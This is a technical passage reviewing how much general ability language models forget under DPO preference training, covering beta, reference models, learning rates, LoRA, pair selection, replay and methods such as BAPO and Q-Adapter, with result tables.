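Few studies compare online reinforcement learning directly with DPO. Thede and colleagues trained three of their models with GRPO, using about 41,000 legal samples and a reward model for legal answers. The models forgot about 4% on average, which Thede and colleagues describe as comparable to DPO. Llama lost more than the other two at following instructions and keeping to an output format. The GRPO runs used different data from the DPO runs, and Thede and colleagues did not report their domain gains, so the difference between 4% for GRPO and 2.4% for DPO is not evidence that DPO causes less forgetting. Li and colleagues found that PPO caused somewhat less forgetting than DPO in three domains but collapsed in the fourth.

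In theory, DPO has no disadvantage. If correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the RLHF optimum with a very small $\beta$ is the starting model with the wrong answers removed, which is the nearest accurate solution from the example above. More generally, no policy with the same average reward is closer to the reference model than the RLHF optimum, when KL divergence is measured in the order RLHF uses. If DPO reached this optimum, it would have the property that Shenfeld and colleagues credit to reinforcement learning.

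On off-policy pairs, there is little reason to expect DPO to reach it, since many other policies satisfy the loss equally well. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy as it changes, so a shift towards answers unlike either response in a pair soon affects the reward, whereas DPO gets no such signal. DPO should therefore compare worst with online training when the data resembles DSP and P-Soups, whose responses come from other models. This is an inference from experiments on SFT and reinforcement learning, because none of the main results above measures ordinary DPO's KL divergence and forgetting together.

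The KL measure also needs careful interpretation when the new task is a preference, because much of the divergence on the training prompts is intended. The fitted curves for mathematics don't show how much forgetting to expect in that case. The measure is more useful for choosing between training runs that have learned the same preference equally well.

### Why DPO might forget less than SFT

Thede and colleagues attribute DPO's stability mainly to the reference model. But with $\beta=0.1$, the value used in CapTrack, the reference model restrains early training very little because the weight on each pair falls slowly. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models using GRPO without a KL penalty, and the models still forgot little, so stability doesn't require a reference model.

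Smaller updates probably explain part of the gap in CapTrack's main runs, where DPO's learning rate was a fifth of SFT's. They can't easily explain the gap in the matched runs, unless DPO also learned much less there. The learning rate and number of training steps also don't fully determine the size of the overall update, because steps in different directions partly cancel out.

The evidence for a third explanation, that preference pairs resemble the model's own outputs, is weaker. Thede and colleagues don't report how likely the assistants were to write the responses in their pairs. When Razin and colleagues trained assistants on pairs the assistants had written themselves, refusals of unsafe requests fell sharply, so using pairs that are on-policy at the start of training is not enough to prevent forgetting.

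The contrast between the two responses may matter more than who wrote them. SFT makes the whole training answer more likely, including its length, layout and tone. DPO subtracts the gradient for the rejected response from the gradient for the chosen one, so features that both share tend to cancel. If two legal answers are equally long but one is more accurate, SFT on the better answer trains the model to match its length as well as its accuracy, while DPO on the pair has little effect on length. This would explain why CapTrack's largest differences between SFT and DPO are in features such as answer length, but none of these studies tested the explanation directly.

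By the same reasoning, DPO should protect less against forgetting when the chosen and rejected responses differ in style by design. In DSP, the habits of the general assistant don't cancel out, and DPO trains the model directly against them. That fits the results on Llama 3.1, where DPO harmed instruction following nearly as much as SFT did.

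## Which training choices decide how much DPO forgets?

A developer using DPO chooses $\beta$, the reference model, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, which weights to train and which preference pairs to use. Few experiments vary one of these while holding the rest fixed. The clearest results so far are on the learning rate and the choice of pairs. Raising $\beta$ reduces forgetting, but the model also learns less of the new preference.

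### How strong β should be

A higher $\beta$ makes the updates on a pair shrink sooner, but differences between low values matter little at first. In the running example, when A has become 100 times as likely as B, the weight on the pair is still 0.49 with $\beta=0.01$ and 0.39 with $\beta=0.1$, so the two settings may behave almost alike in a short run.

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, trained assistants on HH-RLHF with five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5. Higher values usually preserved more general ability but taught the models less of the preference. Truong and colleagues found the same trade-off with image-and-text models. Neither result shows that a high $\beta$ is better than a low one with earlier stopping. Tang and colleagues found that different values of $\beta$ can lead to the same KL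 divergence if training stops at the right moment.

Very low values carry a separate risk. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on UltraFeedback. The table's scores are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4's answers. The last column gives the share of held-out pairs in which the Mistral model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

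| $\beta$ | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Chosen response more likely (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | unusable output | 70.4% |

With $\beta=0.1$, the Mistral model still gave the rejected response the higher probability in half of the pairs, which is a reason to try lower values. But at $\beta=0.005$, the ranking kept improving while the written answers got worse. This happened at different values of $\beta$ in the two models, so a value that worked for one model may ruin another. Liu and colleagues didn't test knowledge or mathematics, so their results show when DPO makes a model's answers worse, but not how much the model forgets at higher values of $\beta$.

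At $\beta=0.01$, the Mistral model's average answer grew from 205 to 359 tokens. Among common tokens, the token that ends an answer lost the most probability, and it lost more at lower values of $\beta$.

### Which reference model to use

Liu and colleagues also removed the reference model from the loss and changed nothing else. The earlier comparison, in which ORPO forgot more than DPO, did not isolate the reference model in this way. Without it, the best Mistral score was 12.8 instead of 16.3, and the average answer grew to 745 tokens. The reference model therefore seems to preserve at least the tendency to end an answer, though this experiment doesn't show whether it preserves knowledge.

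Replacing the reference model with a stronger one had mixed results. The Mistral model's best score rose to 20.3 when the reference was a better assistant built on the same base model. With that reference, Tulu 2 never improved on its original score, and it produced unusable output at every $\beta$ of 0.1 or below.

When customising a model, using a different model as the reference is a bad idea even if training succeeds. Where the new preference is neutral, the policy should end up behaving like the reference model, so if the reference is another assistant, the policy adopts that assistant's habits and refusals.

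Choosing the reference model is harder in a second round of customisation. If the reference is the latest model, the optimum preserves the first preference, but the total distance from the original assistant can grow. Using the original assistant as the reference limits that distance, but the optimum then does not reflect the first preference at all. A developer who wants both preferences could train on both sets of pairs together, with the original assistant as the reference.

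### Learning rate and number of passes

Drift on prompts outside the dataset depends on how far and in which direction the weights move. Because optimisers such as Adam rescale each gradient, a weight can move by at most roughly the learning rate $\eta$ in one step and about $\eta T$ in $T$ steps. This limit doesn't depend on $\beta$, which can slow training only once margins have grown, and even then the rescaling may partly undo the slowdown.

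Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, varied the learning rate while keeping $\beta$ at 0.1. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles. This raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the articles, which it had to answer from memory, from 41.2% to 56.2%. They then ran one pass of DPO on 52,582 pairs about the same articles, mixed with general pairs. The chosen response was a prepared correct answer and the rejected one came from the model itself.

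| Learning rate | Best accuracy during DPO | Accuracy at the end | Final change from 56.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 52.8% | 47.0% | −9.2 points |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 56.0% | 54.6% | −1.6 points |
| $2.5\times10^{-7}$ | 56.5% | 56.3% | +0.1 points |

The highest learning rate, also used in the original DPO paper, undid most of what the model had just learned. Some of this loss was a formatting problem, since only 59% to 84% of the answers in such runs followed the required format. The lowest rate did no harm, but no rate improved accuracy by more than chance would explain.

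Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that a lower learning rate, fewer pairs and earlier stopping are interchangeable, because the total update is proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. Their results fit this only roughly. Accuracy was 52.8% after a quarter of the run at $10^{-6}$ and 56.3% after the whole run at $2.5\times10^{-7}$, even though the product is the same for both. This 3.5-point gap is well above the difference of about one point that they measured between reruns. This suggests that many small steps do less damage than a few large ones, although each setting had only one run.

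Results from different studies also suggest that a higher learning rate causes more forgetting. Thede and colleagues used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$ for one pass and measured an average loss of 2.4% of the starting scores. Kim and colleagues used $5\times10^{-6}$ for three passes over the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. The average over five general tests fell by 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 7% of its starting score, and by 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both groups set $\beta$ to 0.1, so $\beta$ can't explain the difference. But the data and tests also differ, so the learning rate may not explain all of it.

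In Kim and colleagues' Llama run, the score for instruction following (IFEval) fell from 80.6 to 70.7 and the score for school mathematics (GSM8K) from 84.9 to 76.3, while MMLU fell by only 2.6 points. Li and colleagues also found the largest losses in instruction following and mathematics when they customised the same assistant to the DSP domains.

Extra passes over the same preference pairs should make forgetting worse, because they widen the margins on those pairs without adding information about the preference. None of these experiments isolates the effect. Liu and colleagues trained for three passes but kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. That guards against overfitting to the preference data, but it can't detect a drop in mathematical performance.

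### LoRA and model merging

LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two small matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. Lee and colleagues used $r=32$ and $\alpha=64$ to customise Phi-3-mini. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, rank 32 means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The low rank restricts the directions in which the matrix can change, but not the size of the change. LoRA runs also use much higher learning rates. Lee and colleagues' rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ was 100 times the middle rate in the table above, though the two aren't directly comparable because LoRA trains different parameters.

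Lee and colleagues found more forgetting at higher LoRA ranks. Thede and colleagues found the same with models trained on legal data, where lower ranks reduced both forgetting and legal performance. The large losses that Li and colleagues measured on Llama 3.1 also came from LoRA training.

Model merging is a way to shrink the update after training. The simplest version moves only part of the way from the old weights $\theta_0$ to the new ones $\theta_1$:

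$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\lambda\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

Thede and colleagues used a variant called TIES, which keeps only the largest weight changes, here the top tenth. Again, a larger share of the trained weights gave the model more legal skill but made it forget more.

For a small update, halving the merging weight $\lambda$ roughly halves the margin on the preference pairs and divides the KL divergence by four. But the worst-case loss of accuracy under Pinsker's inequality depends on the square root of the divergence, so it also halves. The practical advantage of merging is that a developer can try many values of $\lambda$ without training again.

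These experiments on rank and merging mainly used SFT models, which forgot far more than the DPO models in the same study. The trade-off probably runs in the same direction for DPO, but its size may differ.

### Which pairs to train on

Kim and colleagues looked for properties of preference pairs that predict forgetting. They proposed three:

- The reference margin is the average log probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, under the reference model. They expected trouble at both extremes. If the margin is very high, the model already agrees and has little to learn; if it is very low, training has to overturn a strong habit.
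- The length difference is the number of tokens in the chosen response minus the number in the rejected one.
- Text similarity measures how much vocabulary a pair shares with general test material, with rare words counting for more.

The length difference matters because DPO sums log probabilities over tokens. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 300, and training lowers the log probability of every token in both by 0.01. The chosen response loses 1 nat and the rejected one 3, so the margin grows by 2. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, although the model has become less likely to write either response and has learned nothing about which is better.

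To test the three properties, Kim and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF by each one in turn, split it into fifths and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each fifth. All runs used the same amount of data, which makes this one of the cleaner experiments on forgetting. The table gives the average drop in score on the five general tests, in points.

| Predicted risk | Sorted by reference margin | Sorted by length difference | Sorted by text similarity |
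|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Highest fifth | 3.48 | 2.19 | 0.85 |

The fifth of pairs with the most extreme reference margins did by far the most damage. Training on them also improved accuracy on held-out preferences the least, by 1.75 points compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the other fifths. The pattern for length is weaker. HumanEval, one of the five tests, is small, so differences of about a point in the average could be due to chance.

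Text similarity didn't predict forgetting. Kim and colleagues had argued that pairs with unfamiliar vocabulary update different parameters and so leave general abilities intact, but their results don't support this. The model did learn the preference better from the less similar pairs.

They then combined the three scores into a selection method, BALIGN, which keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total risk. The table compares it with training on all pairs, on a random 5%, and on the 5% chosen by an earlier method, Selective DPO. Each cell shows the loss on general tests, followed by the gain in how often the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

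| Model and preference | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN 5% | Selective DPO 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.4 / 3.8 | 2.1 / 3.2 | 0.9 / 4.6 | 5.2 / 5.6 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.4 / 8.7 | 1.1 / 7.0 | 0.9 / 10.8 | 5.4 / 10.5 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.3 / 3.3 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.4 / 3.4 | 2.2 / 3.4 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.5 / 8.1 | 0.7 / 3.5 | 0.1 / 8.4 | 3.4 / 8.9 |

Most of the reduction in forgetting comes from training less. Using 5% of the pairs cuts the number of steps from about 1,030 to about 50, and choosing that 5% at random removes between half and four fifths of the forgetting. BALIGN's advantage over random selection is small. For Llama on helpfulness, it comes almost entirely from HumanEval, where the model solved 106 problems after BALIGN and 97 after random selection. Without that test, the average loss is 0.6 points with BALIGN and 0.8 with random selection.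 BALIGN's gains on the preference being trained are more convincing, especially for harmlessness.

Selective DPO provides stronger evidence that the choice of training pairs affects forgetting. It keeps only the pairs that are easiest for other DPO models trained on separate parts of the data. In all four comparisons, this caused two to five times as much forgetting as training on randomly selected pairs for the same number of steps. Using a small dataset therefore doesn't guarantee little forgetting.

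BALIGN may be hard to use for customisation. A preference for concise answers requires pairs of unequal length. In DSP, the chosen response is often one that the assistant would rarely write, so many pairs probably have extreme reference margins by design. Filtering out these pairs could remove the preference as well as the risk. Kim and colleagues tested BALIGN only on HH-RLHF.

### Pairs whose rejected answer is correct

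In both DSP and P-Soups, a rejected response can be perfectly good, a problem that Yamamoto and Kawahara studied. A language model judged two thirds of the rejected answers in their data about articles to be factually right. The share was 85% in a second dataset about facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for. Plain DPO on the second dataset lowered overall accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%.

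Style-debiased DPO reverses the pairs whose rejected answer is correct, so that training favours that answer. It also weights the reversed pairs so that differences in style cancel out. If one third of the rejected answers are wrong, each reversed pair gets a weight of one half, and the style effects add up to $\tfrac13\times1-\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=0$. A further penalty stops the correct answers from losing probability. Accuracy on the changing facts rose to 98.2%. On the articles, it peaked at 59.2% and ended at 58.0%, compared with 56.2% before.

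Removing the pairs whose rejected answer was correct worked less well. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, filtering with a judge that could read the source article left about a third of the pairs, and accuracy still ended at 48.8%. Filtering with a judge that saw only the two answers left about 11%, and accuracy ended at 56.0%. The second run probably did less damage because it was much shorter.

This approach suits customising a model for a subject, where style is a distraction, but it would defeat the purpose of customising an assistant to be witty or concise, because it cancels the style signal the developer wants.

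### Data for prompts outside the new domain

Developers can also add data for prompts that the new preferences don't cover. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested how well preference training in one domain carries over to another. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and had it summarise news articles. GPT-5-nano compared its summaries with human-written ones.

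When both SFT and DPO used only Reddit data, the model won 38% of these comparisons. It won 69% when the SFT stage mixed Reddit and news data, even though the preference pairs still came only from Reddit. With artificial pairs for news, in which a larger model's summary was the chosen response, it won 79%, but training on these pairs made its summaries much less varied.

The experiment used raw models with no earlier assistant training, so it measures how far a new skill spreads, not how much of an old one survives. Still, it suggests that a modest amount of data from outside the preference domain can make a large difference. The loss of variety also points to a risk of using artificial data, because an assistant that gives everyone the same answer has lost some of what it could do.

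Replay uses the same idea to protect old abilities. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment on articles, nearly half of the pairs in the preference stage were general ones from HH-RLHF. The average over six general benchmarks fell by 7.1 points from the original assistant to the final model, but only 0.8 points of this came from the preference stage and the rest from earlier training on synthetic text. Other preference methods in the study, including plain DPO, had similarly small losses.

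Yamamoto and Kawahara think replay contributed to this stability but did not measure how much. Its contribution may have been small. In their experiment on changing facts, general pairs made up only about a tenth of the data, yet benchmark scores fell by just 1.3 points. The replay pairs also appear to be the same 43,835 helpfulness pairs that Kim and colleagues used, and Llama still lost 5.4 points when trained on them at a learning rate ten times higher.

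Replaying general preference pairs with DPO can itself cause drift. The loss on each pair pushes the model towards one answer and away from the other, so replay trains the model further on general preferences rather than keeping it as it is.

General data also had mixed effects when Thede and colleagues used it in place of legal data. The models lost slightly more of their mathematics and reasoning ability and got worse at refusing unsafe requests, but they coped better with rephrased questions and formatted their output better. Removing the general part of the legal mixture also helped some abilities and harmed others. These results average SFT and DPO together, so they don't show what replay does for DPO alone, but they give no reason to expect that any general data will protect every ability.

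### A procedure for a customisation run

The following procedure puts the settings with the clearest effects first.

1. Fix the starting assistant, use it as the reference model, and set aside some preference pairs and prompts for testing. Fix the test prompts and the sampling settings too.
2. Score the assistant before training on knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, and both harmful and harmless requests. Add other languages, code or tool use if its users depend on them. Record its answer length and how often it follows the required format. Run the tests twice to see how much the scores vary by chance.
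3. Keep $\beta$ at 0.1 and make one pass over the data at three or more learning rates, saving several checkpoints from each run. When training all the weights, $2\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ is a reasonable range. LoRA needs its own, higher range.
4. Judge how well each checkpoint has learned the preference from answers it writes, since the ranking of fixed pairs can improve while the answers get worse. Among checkpoints that have learned it equally well, choose the one that has lost least.
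5. Only then vary $\beta$, the LoRA rank, the selection of pairs or the share of replay, one at a time. Compare any selected subset with a random subset of the same size, and compare runs with and without replay at the same number of steps.
6. Estimate the KL divergence by sampling answers to customisation prompts and to unrelated ones. A large value on the first may be intended, while a large value on the second is a reason to look for lost abilities.
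7. Repeat the best setting with at least two other random seeds, and test it on benchmarks that played no part in choosing it. Otherwise the winning checkpoint may owe part of its score to luck.

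## Do modified methods keep more of the old model without learning less?

The settings discussed so far change how far DPO moves a model but not the loss itself, which depends only on the gap between two responses. Several groups have added something to also hold the chosen response, the assistant's own earlier answer, or the entire old model in place. Another group trains with SFT and DPO at the same time instead of one after the other. Only the people who proposed the last three of these ideas seem to have tested them, so their results need more caution than usual.

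### Keeping the chosen response likely

Pal and colleagues introduced DPOP in 2024 to prevent likelihood displacement. Write $a$ for the change in the chosen response's log probability since the start of training, and $b$ for the same change in the rejected response. The DPO loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(a-b))$. DPOP subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(a-b-\lambda\max(0,-a)\big)\Big)$$

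The penalty is zero when the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Otherwise, the expression inside becomes $\beta((1+\lambda)a-b)$. With $\lambda=5$, a one-nat drop in the chosen response's log-probability then counts six times as much as the same drop in the rejected response's.

The running example included a policy that gives the concise answer A only once in 100 replies, yet has the same DPO loss (0.489) as much better policies. A's log-probability has fallen by 3.7 nats under this policy. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=5$, the policy's DPOP loss is 1.61, more than twice the loss at the start of training, so DPOP rules it out. But DPOP does not protect responses that appear in no pair. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001 incurs no penalty, although C, the assistant's usual style, has almost vanished.

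A simpler repair adds ordinary SFT on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

Unlike DPOP's penalty, this term keeps training the model to copy the chosen response even after that response has become more likely than it was before training. On a dataset such as DSP, where another model wrote the responses, this brings back some of the risk of SFT.

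The effect of $\alpha$ also depends on whether the SFT loss is summed or averaged over the response's tokens. At the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the chosen response's log probability has a magnitude of 0.05. With $\alpha=0.2$, the SFT term's gradient is four times as large if the loss is summed, but only 1/25 as large if it is averaged over 100 tokens.

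*Thomson* (2026), on the continual training of frontier models, reports that plain SFT quickly degraded general capability, even with a broad data mixture that included replay, while DPO was much more robust. The training recipe therefore has no separate SFT stage and combines DPO with SFT on tasks where the model needs help following instructions or formatting output. These results are a reason to use SFT sparingly. They don't show that adding SFT to DPO protects old abilities, because the SFT was added to teach instruction following and formatting.

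### Anchoring the old answer

Lee and colleagues saw the base response lose probability during DPO and designed BAPO (Base-Anchored Preference Optimization) to stop this. Before training, the assistant answers every training prompt. Training then penalises the policy whenever it makes that answer $y_b$ less likely than the reference model did:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BAPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi(y_b\mid x)}\right)$$

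The main BAPO experiments use $\lambda=5$. In the running example, suppose C is the base response. The RLHF optimum lowers its probability from 0.2 to 0.047, which would add a penalty of $5\times1.44=7.2$, far more than the whole DPO loss. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.792, 0.008 and 0.2 has the same DPO loss without this penalty, so its BAPO loss is lower.

So the anchor selects one of the many policies that DPO scores equally. But it can also block the customisation. If the reference model gave C 95% of the time, the anchor would push the policy to do the same, leaving at most 5% for concise answers. The policy could still rank A above B on every pair, so accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor measure of how much a BAPO model has learned.

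The anchor is related to the KL divergence. If the base responses are random samples from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over them estimates $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, and cutting off the negative values cannot lower the average. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured on the new task's prompts, predicts forgetting. Unlike DPO, BAPO penalises it directly, but with only one sample per prompt and only on the training prompts.

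### BAPO and DPOP on Phi-3-mini

Lee and colleagues compared these methods on the ten customised versions of Phi-3-mini described earlier. They also included RSO, a 2023 preference method with neither kind of anchor. The table shows the methods' average scores over four tests of common sense and science (PIQA, SIQA, ARC-Challenge and ScienceQA) and over the four groups of MMLU subjects. "Pairs" is the share of held-out pairs on which the policy favours the chosen response.

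| Method | P-Soups: four tests | P-Soups: MMLU | P-Soups: pairs | DSP: four tests | DSP: MMLU | DSP: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 77.9 | 57.8 | – | 77.9 | 57.8 | – |
| DPO | 76.7 | 58.4 | 93.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 | 87.1 |
| DPOP | 77.3 | 60.2 | 92.2 | 77.6 | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| RSO | 77.7 | 60.0 | 93.0 | 77.6 | 60.0 | 87.1 |
| BAPO | 78.3 | 59.3 | 97.8 | 78.5 | 59.8 | 97.0 |

BAPO beat DPO on all eight tests with both datasets. The gains are small but probably too consistent to be chance. However, they don't seem to require an anchor on the old answer. After training on P-Soups, DPOP, RSO and BAPO each averaged 68.8 over the eight tests, compared with 67.5 for DPO. After DSP, DPOP and RSO again averaged 68.8 and BAPO averaged 69.1. RSO's usual loss ignores a pair once its margin passes a threshold, and stopping early on each pair may protect the model about as well as an anchor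 does.

BAPO's scores vary less between preferences. On MMLU's social science questions, the standard deviation across the six P-Soups styles was 3.0 points with BAPO, 4.5 with DPOP and 8.4 with DPO. This is useful because a developer customises for one preference rather than the average of six, and less variation means fewer bad outcomes. However, BAPO's reported spread of 0.0 on science and engineering after DSP is implausible, because it would mean that four separately trained models got the same score.

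The results on alignment are less clear. After P-Soups, BAPO's honesty score was 80.6, compared with 76.0 for DPO and 79.2 for DPOP. The gap between BAPO and DPO is about three questions out of 61. BAPO and DPO both scored 87.9 for harmlessness, while DPOP kept the original model's 89.7. DPOP's alignment scores after DSP appear to be a copy of another method's, so they can't be used.

Most surprisingly, BAPO ranked held-out DSP pairs correctly 97% of the time, ten percentage points more than DPO. Lee and colleagues explain that when the base response's probability stays steady, training can raise the chosen response's probability further. Their supporting proof assumes that general alignment and the personal preference depend on separate features. Of the $d$ features in total, $k$ determine the preference. If the general part is already known, the number of samples needed to learn the preference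 falls from order $\sqrt d$ to order $\sqrt k$.

That assumption fails where style affects quality, as in the earlier example of a model that gives bare results instead of full working. One saved answer per prompt also provides much less information for training than the proof assumes. And a BAPO model could do well on the ranking measure without changing its behaviour. Comparing the models' written answers would show whether the gain is real.

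A second model gives little support. With Gemma-2B, the gains almost disappear:

| Gemma-2B | ScienceQA | MMLU | HHH-Alignment | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 51.9 | 28.8 | 67.4 | – |
| DPO on P-Soups | 51.3 | 28.0 | 63.9 | 95.4 |
| BAPO on P-Soups | 51.5 | 28.1 | 64.2 | 95.4 |
| DPO on DSP | 51.5 | 28.3 | 66.1 | 98.2 |
| BAPO on DSP | 51.6 | 28.5 | 66.1 | 98.3 |

DPO on P-Soups lowered this model's alignment score by 3.5 points, and the anchor recovered only 0.3 of those points. Lee and colleagues say the experiment confirms that BAPO works on another architecture, but differences of 0.1 to 0.3 points are too small to show that.

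Raising $\lambda$ from zero, which is plain DPO, generally improved both retention and preference learning on Phi-3-mini, but the benefit levelled off at high values. Lee and colleagues suggest that $\lambda$ should adapt to the preference, but leave that to later work. They also acknowledge that if a user wants risky humour and the base response is harmless, protecting that response works against the user's request. For the same reason, an anchor preserves any bias in the old assistant.

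BAPO takes more computation to train than DPO because each pair comes with a third response. A developer can generate the base responses once and store them with their reference probabilities, but the policy still has to process the third response at every step. This adds roughly half to the training computation if the responses are equally long. Running the finished model takes no extra computation.

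### Q-Adapter: adding a correction to the old model

Q-Adapter leaves the old model $\pi_1$ unchanged and trains a second network to correct it. At each token, it adds the second network's output to the old model's log probabilities. This is meant to produce the policy discussed earlier, which maximises $\lambda r_1+r_2$. Developers rarely publish the old reward $r_1$, so Li and colleagues derive a method that doesn't need it.

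The derivation uses the soft Q-function $Q(s,a)$. This is the total reward to expect from writing token $a$ after the text $s$ and then continuing in the best way, including a bonus for variety with weight $\alpha$. The best policy gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. For the old model, taking logarithms gives

$$\alpha_1\log\pi_1(a\mid s)=Q_1(s,a)-V_1(s),\qquad V_1(s)=\alpha_1\log\sum_a e^{Q_1(s,a)/\alpha_1}$$

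Let $\tilde Q$ be the soft Q-function for the combined reward, with a variety bonus of weight $\tilde\alpha$. The residual Q-function is the part that the old model doesn't supply, $\hat Q=\tilde Q-\lambda Q_1$. Replacing $Q_1$ with the expression above gives

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)+\lambda\alpha_1\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+\lambda V_1(s)$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. With $\alpha_0=\lambda\alpha_1$, this gives the target policy stated earlier:

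$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\left(\frac{\alpha_0\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+\hat Q(s,a)}{\tilde\alpha}\right)$$

To train $\hat Q$, one needs to connect it to the preference data. A Q-value equals the immediate reward plus the value of the text that follows, $s'$, which a discount factor $\gamma$ can shrink:

$$Q_1(s,a)=r_1(s,a)+\gamma V_1(s'),\qquad \tilde Q(s,a)=\lambda r_1(s,a)+r_2(s,a)+\gamma\tilde V(s')$$

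Subtracting $\lambda$ times the first equation from the second removes $r_1$. The terms with $V_1$ also cancel, which leaves

$$r_2(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\gamma W(s'),\qquad W(s')=\tilde\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\frac{\hat Q(s',a')+\alpha_0\log\pi_1(a'\mid s')}{\tilde\alpha}\right)$$

Every possible output of the second network therefore implies a reward for each token. Li and colleagues add these rewards up along a response and put the totals into the Bradley-Terry loss:

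$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\sum_t r_2(s_t^w,a_t^w)-\sum_t r_2(s_t^l,a_t^l)\right)+\kappa\sum_t\left(r_2(s_t^w,a_t^w)^2+r_2(s_t^l,a_t^l)^2\right)$$

The superscripts mark the chosen and the rejected response. The last term, with a weight written here as $\kappa$, keeps the rewards from growing without limit. Each training step draws a batch of pairs and updates the second network on this loss.

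This loss is closely related to DPO. Q-Adapter and DPO have the same target when $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha_0=\tilde\alpha$. If $W$ is also zero after the last token, the rewards along each response add up to $\tilde\alpha\log(\tilde\pi/\pi_1)$ plus a constant that is the same for both responses. The constant cancels when the responses are compared, which leaves the DPO margin with $\beta=\tilde\alpha$. With these settings, Q-Adapter learns from a pair of responses in the same way as DPO, but it has a different network design and penalises large rewards.

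### Does a frozen model protect unseen prompts?

Li and colleagues expect Q-Adapter to do better than a KL penalty on prompts outside the training data, because it retains the old model entirely. But Q-Adapter's second network learns only from the preference pairs, and its output can change the answer to any prompt. The model keeps its old behaviour on a mathematics problem, for example, only if the second network gives all plausible next tokens about the same value.

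Small errors there can matter. Suppose the old model gives the right digit 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, and $\alpha_0=\tilde\alpha=0.1$. If the second network scores the wrong digit 0.22 higher than the right one, the two digits become equally likely. The penalty on large rewards doesn't prevent this, because it too applies only to the training pairs.

Both Q-Adapter and DPO with LoRA freeze the old weights. But a LoRA update changes the computation that produces the answer, while Q-Adapter always starts from the old model's intact log probabilities. At the same settings, it takes a stray difference of 0.69 to overturn a token with 99.9% probability, so confident behaviour should survive better than uncertain behaviour.

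The experiments support this milder claim. In the 2024 preprint, Li and colleagues customised Llama-3 8B to the four DSP domains. The table shows the range across the domains.

| Test | Before | DPO | Q-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, problems solved out of 164 | 89 | 80–89 | 95–101 |
| MathQA | 40.7 | 37.1–39.9 | 39.9–40.7 |
| GSM8K subset | 46.8 | 37.1–47.4 | 46.5–53.3 |
| MMLU subset | 61.5 | 59.5–62.8 | 60.8–64.6 |

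With Q-Adapter, MathQA scores stayed almost level and HumanEval scores rose. A ratio $\alpha_0/\tilde\alpha$ above 1 may be the cause, because it would make the old model's most likely tokens even more likely and so reduce random slips. Q-Adapter also seems to have learned the new preferences, since its win rates against the original model, judged by GPT-4-turbo, were close to those of SFT.

The experiment that trained for helpfulness and then harmlessness is a harder test. The last two rows show win rates against the model before harmlessness training.

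| Test | Before | DPO | PPO | Q-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | 39.1 | 22.6 | 33.0 | 34.3 |
| MMLU subset | 55.8 | 29.3 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| GSM8K subset | 23.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 21.0 |
| Helpfulness, win rate | – | 7.3 | 38.7 | 42.4 |
| Harmlessness, win rate | – | 66.9 | 71.6 | 71.0 |

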